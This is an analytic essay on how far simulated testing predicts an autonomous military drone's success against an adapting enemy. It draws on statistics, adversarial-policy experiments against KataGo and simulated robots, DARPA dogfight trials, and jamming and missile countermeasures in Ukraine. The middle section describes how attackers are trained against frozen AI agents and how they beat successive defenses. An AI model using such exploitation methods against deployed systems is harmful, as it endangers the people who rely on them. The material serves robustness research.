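The enemy's choice of tricks also complicates any estimate of u. Suppose engineers invent ten new tricks, try each against the drone, and find that it fails 20 percent of the time on average. Setting u at 0.2 would probably be a mistake, because a real enemy would drop the tricks that don't work and repeat the ones that do. An enemy would also have reason to use a working trick on more missions, so p tends to be higher when u is high.

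An average can also hide the risk of losing many drones at once. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues warned in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, that machines with the same design and training are likely to share failure modes. If 100 drones each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing, a raid will lose about ten. But if the 10 percent is the chance that the enemy has a countermeasure that defeats every drone, most raids will lose none and about one in ten will lose all 100. Losses average ten per raid in both cases, but a commander would plan for them very differently.

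### Carrying a result into a changed environment

If the drone reacts to any given conditions as it did before, its failure rate can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new environments. This distance is the largest difference between the two environments in the probability of any one set of conditions. In the example above, the share of missions with smoke rises from 1 percent to 50 percent, so the distance is 0.49. The drone's failure rate rises by about 0.29, which is within the limit.

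Bounds of this kind are common in machine learning research, because a program trained in one setting often has to work in another. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes an early version that also allows for changes in what counts as the right answer. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) states that the simplest bound is often too pessimistic, because it allows a program's errors to fall anywhere, including where the environment has changed most. This pessimism is more reasonable in war, because the enemy is trying to change the environment exactly where the drone makes errors.

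The bound doesn't help with unknown threats, however, because calculating it requires the probabilities in both environments. The testers know the probabilities in their simulation because they chose them, but for the real war they would need the probability of threats they can't name. Even if the simulation were perfect except for its missing threats, the testers would still have to find p, because the distance would equal p. The bound on the overall failure rate would then be m + p, almost the same as the earlier formula gives with u = 1.

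### Estimating threats that nobody has seen

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, approximates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. It equals the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

Suppose a unit logs 100 enemy actions against its drones: 70 cases of jamming, 20 of spoofing, 6 of decoys, and one each of smoke, a laser, a net and a shotgun ambush. Four types appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next action will be of a new type is 4/100, or 4 percent. The estimate works by treating each entry in turn as if it were the next action and comparing it with the other 99. Only the four single cases would be of a new type.

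If the threat model contained every type in the log, 4 percent would be a reasonable first estimate of p, as long as the enemy's next action came from the same mix as the first 100. An enemy that reacts to the drone changes that mix. It might also save a new device for a major offensive, and the device would not appear in the log until then.

Applying the estimate to simulated flights would be worse. In ten thousand flights against the two types of jammer, no type would appear exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new threat would be zero. That is correct for the simulation but useless for predicting new threats in the war. With real logs, the method may still work over periods too short for the enemy to react. A unit could also treat a sudden increase in types seen once as a warning that the enemy is experimenting.

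Sparrow and colleagues point out that an autonomous system's behavior depends on combinations of sensor readings, stored information, mission and possible actions, and that there are far too many combinations to test. Testers would normally use a representative sample, which requires knowing how often each combination occurs, but they think these frequencies are probably unknown "even in the absence of an adversary". For example, the drone's testers may not know how often low sun, fresh snow and outdated ground images will occur together. This also makes the estimate of m less certain than the rule of three implies.

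*Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow 2018), by two of the same authors, explains why careful test design doesn't fully solve this. It compares autonomous systems with car tires. Engineers can test a tire on a few combinations of surface, temperature and water and infer how it will perform on the rest, because they know which factors matter and where performance changes sharply. Elsewhere, they can expect it to change smoothly. These conditions generally won't all hold for autonomous systems. According to the paper, programs will still have to produce evidence that unidentified catastrophic risks are extremely rare, whereas the usual risk charts cover risks that have already been identified.

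Sparrow and colleagues at IDA still expect simulation to be essential, especially for finding areas where a system behaves badly, and they see no new testing problem for simple automation such as anti-lock brakes. Where sampling fails, they recommend combining all available evidence into an argument that the system is dependable. The military already does this with explosives, fielding them after analysis puts the chance of a catastrophic failure below about one in a million, a level too low to confirm by testing. That precedent is weaker for enemy countermeasures, because an enemy can change its tactics but not the chemistry of an explosive.

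### The objection that p and u are guesses

A skeptic can reply that nobody has measured p or u, so the formula produces whatever ceiling its user wants. The choice of values certainly matters. These are the ceilings for a range of plausible ones:

| | u = 0.1 | u = 0.3 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |
| p = 0.1 | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| p = 0.3 | 97% | 91% | 70% |

A range from 70 to 99.9 percent is too wide to settle whether a drone is fit for service. The formula supports the claim that extra runs leave pu unchanged, which holds for every value in the table. It can't show that the ceiling is low, so it doesn't by itself support the broader claim that simulation deserves little weight.

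Leaving out p and u also involves guessing. An official who treats the simulated success rate as the drone's real success rate is assuming that unmodeled threats never occur, or that the drone handles them as well as modeled ones. Few officials would defend either assumption if asked to write it down.

They can also use the formula in reverse. If the drone has to succeed on 95 percent of its missions, pu can't exceed 0.05. The program office then has to argue that the enemy will rarely surprise the drone, that the drone will survive most surprises, or some combination of the two. Intelligence analysts can challenge the first claim, and engineers can challenge the second.

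Past experience can narrow the guesses a little. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose a threat-modeling office has produced five models, and each remained adequate through its first year of war. By the same formula, the sixth has a 6/7 chance of doing so and about a 14 percent chance of not doing so. The calculation is crude because it assumes that all six wars are alike, but officials can at least check the record behind it.

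Strigini (2025) defended simplified calculations of this kind in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Strigini wrote that the assumption that nothing changes is normally wrong, but that checking a claim under the best possible conditions helps to reveal how overoptimistic it is. If the drone's test record is too short to support the required success rate against a fixed enemy, it is also too short against one that adapts. However, a record that is long enough for a fixed enemy may still be inadequate for an adaptive one.

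The formula is least reliable when changes to the drone affect what the enemy does. If better protection against jamming lowers m but prompts new countermeasures, testers who hold p constant will overestimate the benefit.

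## Experiments in which opponents learned to beat strong AI agents

The value of u in the ceiling formula, the drone's failure rate against unmodeled threats, is a guess. Researchers have measured a similar failure rate for AI programs that play games. They take a program with an excellent record, freeze it so it stops learning, and train a second program solely to beat it. The frozen program often loses most of its games, sometimes to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

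### A robot that wins by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) ran this experiment with simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies*. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained the runner for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which programs learn by playing against current or past versions of themselves and their training partners. A blocker trained the same way won 47 percent of games.

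The attacking blocker trained for only 20 million steps, which takes about eight hours on four processor cores. It could play unlimited games against the frozen runner but had no access to the runner's internal workings. It won 86 percent of games without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched.

When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of games against the same blocker, so the attack worked through what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of games, so strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner. But in a sumo game, where falling means losing, attackers did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three humanoid wrestlers.

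Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner. No people played in these games, so the study can't show whether a person could copy either trick.

### The Go program KataGo

The simulated robots were not very capable, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a strong player had similar flaws. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their attackers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its internal values. Anyone with a working copy of a program has this level of access, which is called gray-box access.

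The first attacker took 0.13 percent as much computing to train as KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a second attacker against the protected version, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's training had used. It won 97 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

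This attacker lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A drone with a similar flaw might report high confidence in its position until shortly before it crashed. The attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs.

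People can use the ring trick without computer help during a game. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

### Attempts to fix the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against the updated program. After further training, the attacker won 47 percent of its games, even though KataGo was searching much further ahead than in the earlier 50.

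Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- **More training on ring positions.** The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original attacker. Retraining that attacker, with 8 percent of the computing spent on the defense, brought its win rate back to 92 percent. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
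- **A simulated arms race.** The researchers alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker for nine rounds. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against, but a newly trained one beat it 90 percent of the time.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The team built a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's. A retrained attacker won 78 percent of games against it.

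The table compares attackers before and after they retrained against each defense. The amount of search varies, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Defended program | Old attacker's win rate | Retrained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runner | About 10% | 87% or more |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 92% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A few percent | 90% |
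| Vision transformer program | 2.5% | 78% |

A test report based on the middle column would have called all of these defenses successful. But the defenses did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round KataGo at 512 search steps per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think that training against enough different attacks might eventually work. Human experts could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

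Newer work on robots shows a similar pattern. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents took turns revising attacks on a humanoid robot and defenses for it. The attackers could falsify sensor readings and inject motor commands, which is more access than most enemies would have. The undefended robot failed in 30 of 40 attacked runs. The attacks that caused those failures also made defended robots fail in 79 of 90 runs. Some later attacks kept their false readings just below the defense's alarm threshold, similar to the slow spoofing that could fool the drone.

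Defenses can also have side effects. When Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner only against the attacker, it lost the ability to beat ordinary blockers. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) found that drone controllers trained with more hostile interference produced less predictable results.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

A program that learns by self-play practices only the situations that come up in its training games. If neither side ever builds a large ring of stones, the program can misjudge rings badly without losing a training game because of it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of KataGo's flaw, because changing the type of network did not remove the flaw, but they have not proved this.

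Freezing the program also makes the attacker's task easier. In a two-player game, the next situation depends on the current situation s, the attacker's action a and the victim's action b:

next situation = T(s, a, b)

A frozen victim chooses its actions by a fixed rule π, so b can be replaced by π(s):

next situation = T(s, a, π(s))

Because the victim's policy, π, is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, like the rules of the game. If the victim acts partly at random, π gives the probability of each action. The attacker doesn't have to prepare for an opponent that learns. It can experiment, keep whatever makes the victim blunder, and gradually steer play toward situations that the victim handles badly. Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers often validate safety-critical software and then freeze it. A fielded drone could therefore be a fixed target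 too.

Drones trained against scripted opponents typically cope poorly with new tactics, according to *AgilePE* (2026), which studies drones that chase and evade each other. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that programs trained by simple self-play can become too specialized against their current opponent and lose the ability to beat earlier ones. Both papers describe a common remedy, which is to keep a pool of past opponents and train mostly against the hardest.

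*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained attackers against frozen agents in a two-player game. The attackers succeeded 96 percent of the time from one side and 91 percent from the other against agents trained with a standard method in which each player learns independently. Methods that use a varied population of opponents made agents more robust.

### DARPA's simulated dogfights

In August 2020, an AI agent built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organized by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the opponents that the eight teams' agents faced. The simplest flew straight and level, others chose scripted responses based on the state of the fight, and the most advanced had learned by self-play. The teams' agents later fought each other, and the winner faced the pilot.

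The AlphaDogfight rules left out most of what an enemy could do in a real air battle. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes them from the viewpoint of Lockheed Martin's team, which finished second. An aircraft scored hits by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet, and lost if it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, so neither side could hide or deceive the other's sensors.

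Heron's agent won mainly with accurate head-on gun attacks, which fighter pilots don't typically use, according to *GTRI's Lessons Learned*, by the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which also competed. The agent's developers also hadn't trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The pilot therefore faced an unfamiliar style of fighting. In the fifth fight, the pilot survived the first passes with sharp maneuvers and lasted longer than before, but still lost.

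A person has little chance to find a weakness in five fights, whereas the attacker in the robot study had 20 million time steps. DeMay and colleagues do not report any opponent trained specifically to beat the frozen winner, the kind of test KataGo failed. Lockheed Martin's agent, which had trained against itself and thirty different opponents, also beat the pilot 5–0 but lost the final to Heron's agent 16–4.

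### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA next moved AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots. The first flights, in December 2022, used simulated opponents and weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), program manager Ryan Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results."

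In September 2023, the aircraft flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The crews started with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose passes in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during a dogfight.

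Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, describes some differences between the simulator and the aircraft. Safety rules set a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, ten times the limit in the 2020 simulator, and required at least 1,000 feet between aircraft. Pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, so engineers added a limit on closing speed to its training. Live flights were essential for finding this problem, which concerned how the AI flew rather than how an enemy might exploit it.

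Officials withheld the win-loss record for national security reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Outsiders therefore can't compare the AI's live win rate with its simulated one, which would help them judge how far to trust the simulator.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, noted that the X-62A still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. The Air Force has since started to address the lack of sensors. In April 2026, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept an airborne target, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

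A 2025 project called Have Remy tested whether agents could learn to evade missiles in simplified, randomized simulations and then do so in a real aircraft. Aerospace America reported that at least five agents flew in about half a dozen live flights against simulated missiles, and that participants thought the agents' skills had carried over well. Randomization can prepare an agent for variations in how missiles and aircraft move, but only for the variations that engineers chose to include. The public accounts of these flights do not describe an enemy that was free to jam, deceive or study the AI.

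### How much access an enemy would have

An enemy facing the drone for the first time has no copy to practice against, so it can't simply repeat the KataGo experiment. The Go results are most relevant to war if the enemy can get some of the access those attackers had.

Capturing a drone would give an enemy the most direct way to practice against it. If enemy engineers can extract its software and have a good simulator, they can run the software on artificial camera images and signals and fly it thousands of times overnight, just as the testers did. Encryption or crash damage may prevent them from extracting the software. Without it, they could still feed false signals to an intact drone on a workbench and watch how it steers, but this would allow perhaps hundreds of trials instead of millions.

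If the drone uses the same image-matching software as a civilian product, the enemy can also buy that product and practice on it. In Go, the attacker trained on KataGo won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without further training. But people who understood the ring trick used it to beat both programs and several others. An enemy could similarly learn the general idea of an attack from one product and adapt it by hand.

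Finally, the enemy can learn from repeated encounters. A unit that flies 100 drones a day along the same front gives the enemy about 3,000 chances to observe them in a month. That is far fewer than an automated attacker would normally use, and the enemy can't reset a failed attempt. But soldiers bring knowledge that a newly trained program lacks, and they can share a successful trick with other units.

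KataGo's history gives some reason to doubt that an enemy with limited access would find a subtle flaw. Players had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the ring weakness before their attacker found it. But an attacker in Go can only make legal moves on a board. An enemy in war has many more options, and some of them, such as the ambush at the river bend, require no knowledge of the drone's software.

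These experiments show that u in the ceiling formula can be close to 1 even for a system with an outstanding record against expected opponents. They provide much less evidence about p, the chance that a mission meets such an attack, because p depends on what the enemy can capture, buy or observe.

### Flaws found in simulation

These experiments also support the case for simulation. Automated opponents found KataGo's ring weakness in simulated games, after human players had used the program for years without finding it. If the drone's testers trained an attacker against its navigation software, they might discover that an enemy could wait to jam the drone until it was over a large lake. They could then fix the problem before an enemy found it.

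But KataGo had already trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor without correcting the weakness. An opponent with a different goal exposed it, and more games of the same kind might never have done so. The ring trick also used only moves that the simulator already allowed, so discovering it does not help with threats that a simulation leaves out, such as smoke.

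## How fast countermeasures appeared in recent wars

The attackers in the Go experiments could practice without limit against a program that did not change. Armies at war get far less practice, but in Ukraine they have often needed only weeks or months to counter a weapon that worked well at first. That pace gives some idea of how soon a drone's threat model would go out of date.

The evidence is indirect. Most of the weapons were not autonomous in any strong sense, because people either steered them by radio or entered the target's coordinates before launch. There is also no public sign that they entered service mainly on simulated results, and at least one had passed a live test that included jamming. The cases therefore show that test results of any kind lose value as the enemy changes, but they can't show that simulation did worse than live testing would have.

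### Satellite-guided shells, bombs and rockets

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates the gun crew has entered. It navigates by satellite and by sensors that track its own movement, much as the drone would without its camera. The Army test-fired it in Arizona in early 2014. According to DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, the shell met its accuracy requirement of 10 meters with or without GPS jamming, and half of all the shells landed within 2 meters of the aim point. The public report does not give the power, number or position of the jammers.

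The share of Ukraine's Excalibur shells that hit their targets fell from more than half in early 2023 to below 10 percent over the next several months, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post. The assessments attribute the drop to Russian jamming, with the caveats that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many impacts were not observed.

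*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (Patt, 2024), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes a steeper fall in the shell's effectiveness, from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks. Patt, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, credited the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense research institute. The testimony doesn't give the number of shells behind either percentage. The two accounts differ on the starting point and the speed, but in both the shell lost more than four-fifths of its effectiveness within months.

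Excalibur was not fixed in that period. Ukrainian officials told the Post that Washington stopped sending the shells because so many failed. By then most gun crews had stopped using them, partly because each one needed time-consuming calculations and programming. Jamming may not fully explain the failures, since some Western shells that don't rely on GPS also became less effective, and the Ukrainians didn't know why.

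The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, faced two rounds of Russian countermeasures in five months. Ukraine began using it in February 2023 and surprised the Russians. Within weeks they were jamming it, and bombs missed by 20 meters to more than a kilometer. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses leaked American documents that also showed the effect. In May the United States and the manufacturers delivered a more resistant guidance system. Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Even so, it stayed above 60 percent for much of the year, and the weapon remained useful.

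Accounts conflict on how much jamming has reduced the effectiveness of HIMARS rockets. One senior Ukrainian official told the Post that they became "completely ineffective" in the war's second year, but the paper also reported that Kyiv still considers them effective, although jamming can push them 15 meters or more off target. An error of that size matters little against an ammunition depot but can make a rocket miss a pontoon bridge. Ukrainian forces responded by sending drones to destroy known jammers before firing the rockets, and the Americans added equipment to improve the launchers' positioning.

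The GBU-39, a small American bomb, held up well in Ukraine when dropped from aircraft but not when launched from the ground against the same enemy. Nearly 90 percent of the bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets. The ground-launched version, which engineers made by fitting the bomb to a rocket, proved ineffective. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said that an adapted weapon, which other experts identified as this one, had failed for several reasons, including jamming, tactics and logistics.

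A senior American defense official told the Post that the Pentagon had expected Russian jamming to defeat some guided weapons. But the 2014 firings could not establish how much jamming a shell would meet over a Ukrainian field nine years later. In the terms used earlier for the drone, testers knew about this threat but may have represented it at the wrong strength.

### Small drones, radio links and optical fiber

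Small American drones fared worse. Skydio, a Californian manufacturer, sent hundreds of its best models to Ukraine, where they flew off course, got lost and fell victim to electronic warfare, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by Babel, a Ukrainian news site. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, conceded that American drones of every class had a reputation there for performing worse than other systems. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) heard at every front-line drone unit she visited in 2025 that drones the U.S. military had brought for testing earlier in the war either could not overcome the jamming or flew shorter distances than expected.

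None of these reports gives a failure rate, and price, fragility and difficult repairs also counted against the drones. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most commercial manufacturers had nowhere to test against realistic jamming. The drones may therefore have been vulnerable to jamming from the start, without any new Russian countermeasure. Skydio responded by developing a new fleet better suited to combat, according to SOFX, a military news site.

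A pilot normally controls a small drone and receives its video by radio. A jammer has to cover the frequencies the drone uses, so the pilot's simplest response is to switch frequencies. The jammer's crew then looks for the new ones, and the pilot switches again. Patt told the subcommittee that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before its users have to reprogram or replace it.

Both armies have also avoided the problem by removing the radio. A fiber-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies, and the pilot's commands and the video travel through the cable. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes such drones as impossible to jam and harder to detect. Russia expanded its use of them against Ukrainian troops and supply routes between April and June 2025, the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025) told Congress. (This office oversees American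 spending and operations related to Ukraine.)

Drones controlled through a cable are no more autonomous than the radio-controlled drones they replaced, because a person still steers them to the target. But they are a countermeasure to jamming, and they make a jammer's past results nearly worthless. A jammer that had stopped 95 percent of radio-controlled drones in tests would stop none of the cable-controlled ones. Armies had already used the same idea for decades to guide anti-tank missiles through wires.

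The next step is to automate more of the drone's flight. In the simplest form, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it if jamming cuts the link during the final approach. More ambitious versions also navigate without satellites or a pilot.

### New uses for ordinary equipment

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked four air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones. Agents had smuggled the drones in by cargo truck and parked near the bases. Because the drones took off so close to their targets, they bypassed much of Russia's layered air defense. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve reported a Defense Intelligence Agency estimate that the drones destroyed at least ten strategic bombers.

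The drones were commercial models that cost roughly $600 to $1,000 each. Human pilots controlled them through Russian mobile phone networks, and AI assisted with navigation and targeting, partly to compensate for signal delays. The operation resembles the ambush at the river bend because the attackers' location was the surprise, rather than their weapons. But it took 18 months to plan.

Russian units have also found new uses for drones. In one tactic, which American officers call "sleep and shoot," a drone waits on the ground and detonates when a Ukrainian vehicle approaches. Other drones carry grenades of riot-control gas to drive soldiers out of trenches. A simulation that represents drones only as flying objects would include neither tactic.

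New tactics sometimes fail. In July 2025 Russia began sending missiles and drones around Kyiv at different altitudes to approach from all directions, but not many more of them got through. Failed tactics attract less attention, so a list of famous adaptations overstates how often an enemy's new tactics work.

### Patriot against Scuds in 1991

The Patriot is an American air defense system that tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them, with much of the work automated under a human crew's supervision. This makes it closer than a guided shell to an autonomous weapon. During the 1991 Gulf War, it had to stop Scud missiles that Iraq had modified to fly farther. It had never defended against a Scud before, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense*.

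The modified missiles were so badly built that they tended to spiral and break up as they fell. Pieces of fuel tank and body came down alongside the warhead, and the Patriot had trouble distinguishing the warhead from the debris. At least 45 percent of the 158 interceptors fired in the war went after debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*. In testimony to Congress, the physicist Theodore Postol (1992) described an engagement he had reconstructed from photographs. The interceptor appears to have hit a piece of tank, probably in part because the warhead was harder for radar to see.

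Debris from Iraq's missiles acted as decoys by accident, whereas the jamming in Ukraine was deliberate. The missiles broke up regardless of how well the Patriot coped, so records of a few earlier flights would have remained a fair guide to later ones. The case is good evidence that a threat model can omit something important, but not that enemies adapt quickly.

The Patriot's record in the 1991 Gulf War shows how badly an army can misjudge its own weapon. Official estimates of the share of Scuds destroyed started at 100 percent and fell in stages to 52 percent, and the Army had high confidence in only 25 percent. The Patriot's computer recorded a probable kill if the interceptor exploded near the target's calculated position, even if it was too far away to do damage. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target in only about 9 percent of engagements, and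 concluded that nobody could establish the true rate because the Army hadn't collected the data. Reported hit rates from Ukraine deserve similar caution.

A separate failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, came from a software error rather than a change by the enemy. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks there and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery had been running continuously for more than 100 hours, and the error, which grew with running time, made it look for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. Two weeks earlier, Israeli data had shown a loss of accuracy after eight hours. The Army modified the software, but the new version reached Dhahran a day after the attack. A simulation that ran long enough would have exposed the error.

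The debris problem took much longer to fix. RUSI's *Iskander* notes that missile defense has improved markedly over 30 years, partly because of work to overcome the Patriot's poor performance in that war.

### Patriot against Iskanders in 2025

The newer PAC-3 interceptor, which Ukraine received, destroys a missile by colliding with it. According to RUSI, it has succeeded in demonstrations against targets that re-enter the atmosphere much faster than the Iskander-M, the main ballistic missile Russia fires at Ukraine. On paper, those targets were harder to intercept than the Iskander-M.

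By May 2025, Ukrainian officials were reporting that changes to Russian ballistic missiles had made them harder to stop, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*. Ukraine had received its first Patriots about two years earlier. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve wrote that the missiles could now change course and maneuver, and that Ukraine struggled to use the Patriot consistently against them. Ukraine shot down 1 of 7 ballistic missiles on 28 June and stopped 7 of 13 in a larger raid on 9 July.

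Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September, although Russia launched fewer of them, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025). The missiles flew a normal path at first, then dived steeply or maneuvered in ways that made them harder to intercept.

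These percentages are a poor measure of the Patriot itself. OSW, a Polish research institute, pointed out that they cover all of Ukraine's air defenses, and many missiles fall where there is no Patriot battery. RUSI's count for 2025 also shows a different pattern, with Ukraine stopping about 16 percent of ballistic missiles before the summer, 37 percent from June through September, and 18 percent in the first 24 days of October. Defenders tend to stop nearly all the missiles in an engagement or almost none, and six engagements produced 77 percent of the summer's interceptions. One or two raids can thus greatly change a monthly average. Where Patriots were known to be present, RUSI still saw a downward trend from around 2024.

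RUSI also considered what Russia might have changed. A higher flight path would make the missile descend faster and more steeply. The force available for turning grows with the square of speed, so a missile flying twice as fast can turn four times as hard. But the interceptor has hit faster targets, so it should cope with this. Russia might also have improved the Iskander's six decoys, perhaps with new software that helps them deceive the interceptor's radar. RUSI found both explanations plausible but unproven, and thought larger salvos an unlikely cause.

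Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, Ukraine's defense attaché in Washington, confirmed that changes to the missiles' flight paths had reduced interceptions. Roaten reported in *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences* in November 2025 that the manufacturers were working with Ukraine on a response. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman had described much the same problem in May, so the fix took at least six months.

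Unlike the breakup of the Scuds, this change was deliberate, and it was partly foreseeable. A Russian engineering association had written in 2019 that the Iskander steers throughout its flight, and the decoys were already known. A test team could have put both into a simulation in 2020, but it would have had to guess how Russia would combine them and what the decoys' software could do.

Figures from 2026 are even harder to interpret. From September to November, Ukraine intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, about 8 percent of the number one research group estimates Russia launched. But Patriot launchers were often empty during those months, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) explains that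 the war with Iran had worsened the shortage by using up large numbers of interceptors. Missiles that got through because launchers were empty do not show whether Russia had found a way to defeat the Patriot system.

Defenders also regain effectiveness. Ukraine's overall shootdown rate against Russian air attacks rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026, according to Kossov (2026), *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*. The defense ministry credited new air defense systems and improvements to proven ones.

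### The 2026 war with Iran

The fighting with Iran has added less evidence about autonomy than its scale might suggest. According to *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone in Iran* (Simkins, 2026), the United States first used its LUCAS attack drone in combat in February 2026. American engineers had developed it by reverse-engineering Iran's Shahed-136, which shows that armies do take apart each other's drones. There appear to be no public figures on how LUCAS performed under jamming.

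Business Standard's *Iran may have used cheap drones to target US F-15 fighter jet* (2026) reported that Iran may have used several cheap drones to track an American F-15E fighter that was lost on 3 April. If the report is right, Iran combined familiar sensors and missiles in a way that a simulation listing each device separately could easily omit. The F-15E has a human crew, so the incident did not test autonomy.

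### Estimates of the adaptation cycle

Estimates of how quickly the two sides adapt in Ukraine range from weeks to months. Patt told Congress that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Samuel Bendett of CNA, an American research organization, estimated that the two sides develop new drones and new defenses against them on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko estimated that adaptation takes a few months in most cases and a few weeks in some. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on Europe, published both estimates. Ukrainian officials were less precise, telling the Post that they expected weapons effective in 2024 to become much less effective within a year.

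These figures measure different things. Patt's two weeks is the time until the first countermeasures appear, when most of the enemy's units may not have them yet, while the three months for a radio is how long it stays usable. Bendett's range describes the pace of development on both sides. All are expert judgments, not averages from a published data set. They still suggest that, for small drones on an active front, the 90-day average used earlier in the arrival model is nearer the slow end than the fast end.

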